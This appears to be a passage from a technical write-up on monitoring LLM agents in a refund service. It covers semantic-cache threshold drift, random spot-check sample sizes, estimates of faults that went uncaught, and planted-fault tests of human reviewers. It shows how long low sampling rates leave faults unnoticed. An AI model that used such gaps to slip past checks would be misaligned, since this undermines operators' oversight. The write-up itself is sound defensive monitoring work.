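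A threshold can also stop working when requests change. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) set a threshold using the first 10% of a stream of queries. When later queries came from new categories, errors reached 11 to 12.5 times the allowed rate. Their cache, which keeps adjusting its threshold using new evidence, stayed within the limit in all 15 tests.

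These error rates probably overstate the problem for CAIR, which only has to find a query for the same function, not one with the same answer. The operator can add a second safeguard by comparing the current run with the stored one. If an unexpected agent runs, the service can turn on every remaining check and inspect the earlier outputs before it pays.

The ranking saves much time only if the fallback is rare. In the earlier illustrative example, full checking adds 9.7 seconds to a refund and three checks add about 3.2 seconds. If 5% of requests are unfamiliar, the average delay is 3.6 seconds. If a strict threshold sends 80% of requests to full checking, the average delay rises to 8.4 seconds.

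### How many random checks to run

Random checks on low-ranked agents show whether the ranking has left a serious source of faults unguarded. Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs are faulty and a check catches a share c of those faults. The number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × c)

which is roughly 3 / (p × c). The table assumes that the shop approves 200 refunds a day and checks a random 5% of the agent's outputs, or ten a day.

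| Fault rate | Checks needed if they catch every fault | Checks needed if they catch 70% | Days needed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 43 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 | 86 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 428 |

A fault rate of 1% could therefore go unnoticed for six weeks. Checking 20% of outputs would cut that time to 11 days. At the earlier cost of 2.1 cents per check, 427 checks cost about $9, so the shop can easily afford to check 20%. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, those 427 checks would flag about three real faults and eight or nine harmless outputs, so a person has to confirm each alarm before the shop changes its ranking.

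The same checks give an estimate of how many faults got through. Cui, Ma and Tang prove a formula for this that holds even when the requests change over time, provided the checks are random. If each output has a chance φ of a check and the checks find A faults, the estimated number that got through is

A × (1 − φ) / φ

With φ at 5%, finding three faults suggests that another 57 got through, assuming the check catches every fault it inspects. If it catches only 70%, the estimate rises to about 83. Both estimates are rough, because by chance the check could easily have found one fault or seven instead of three.

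Random checks can't show how the service would respond to an attack nobody has tried, so the shop can also plant faults, as in the earlier test of its reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests. They also suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed runs and asking them to work out what happened and where someone could have intervened.
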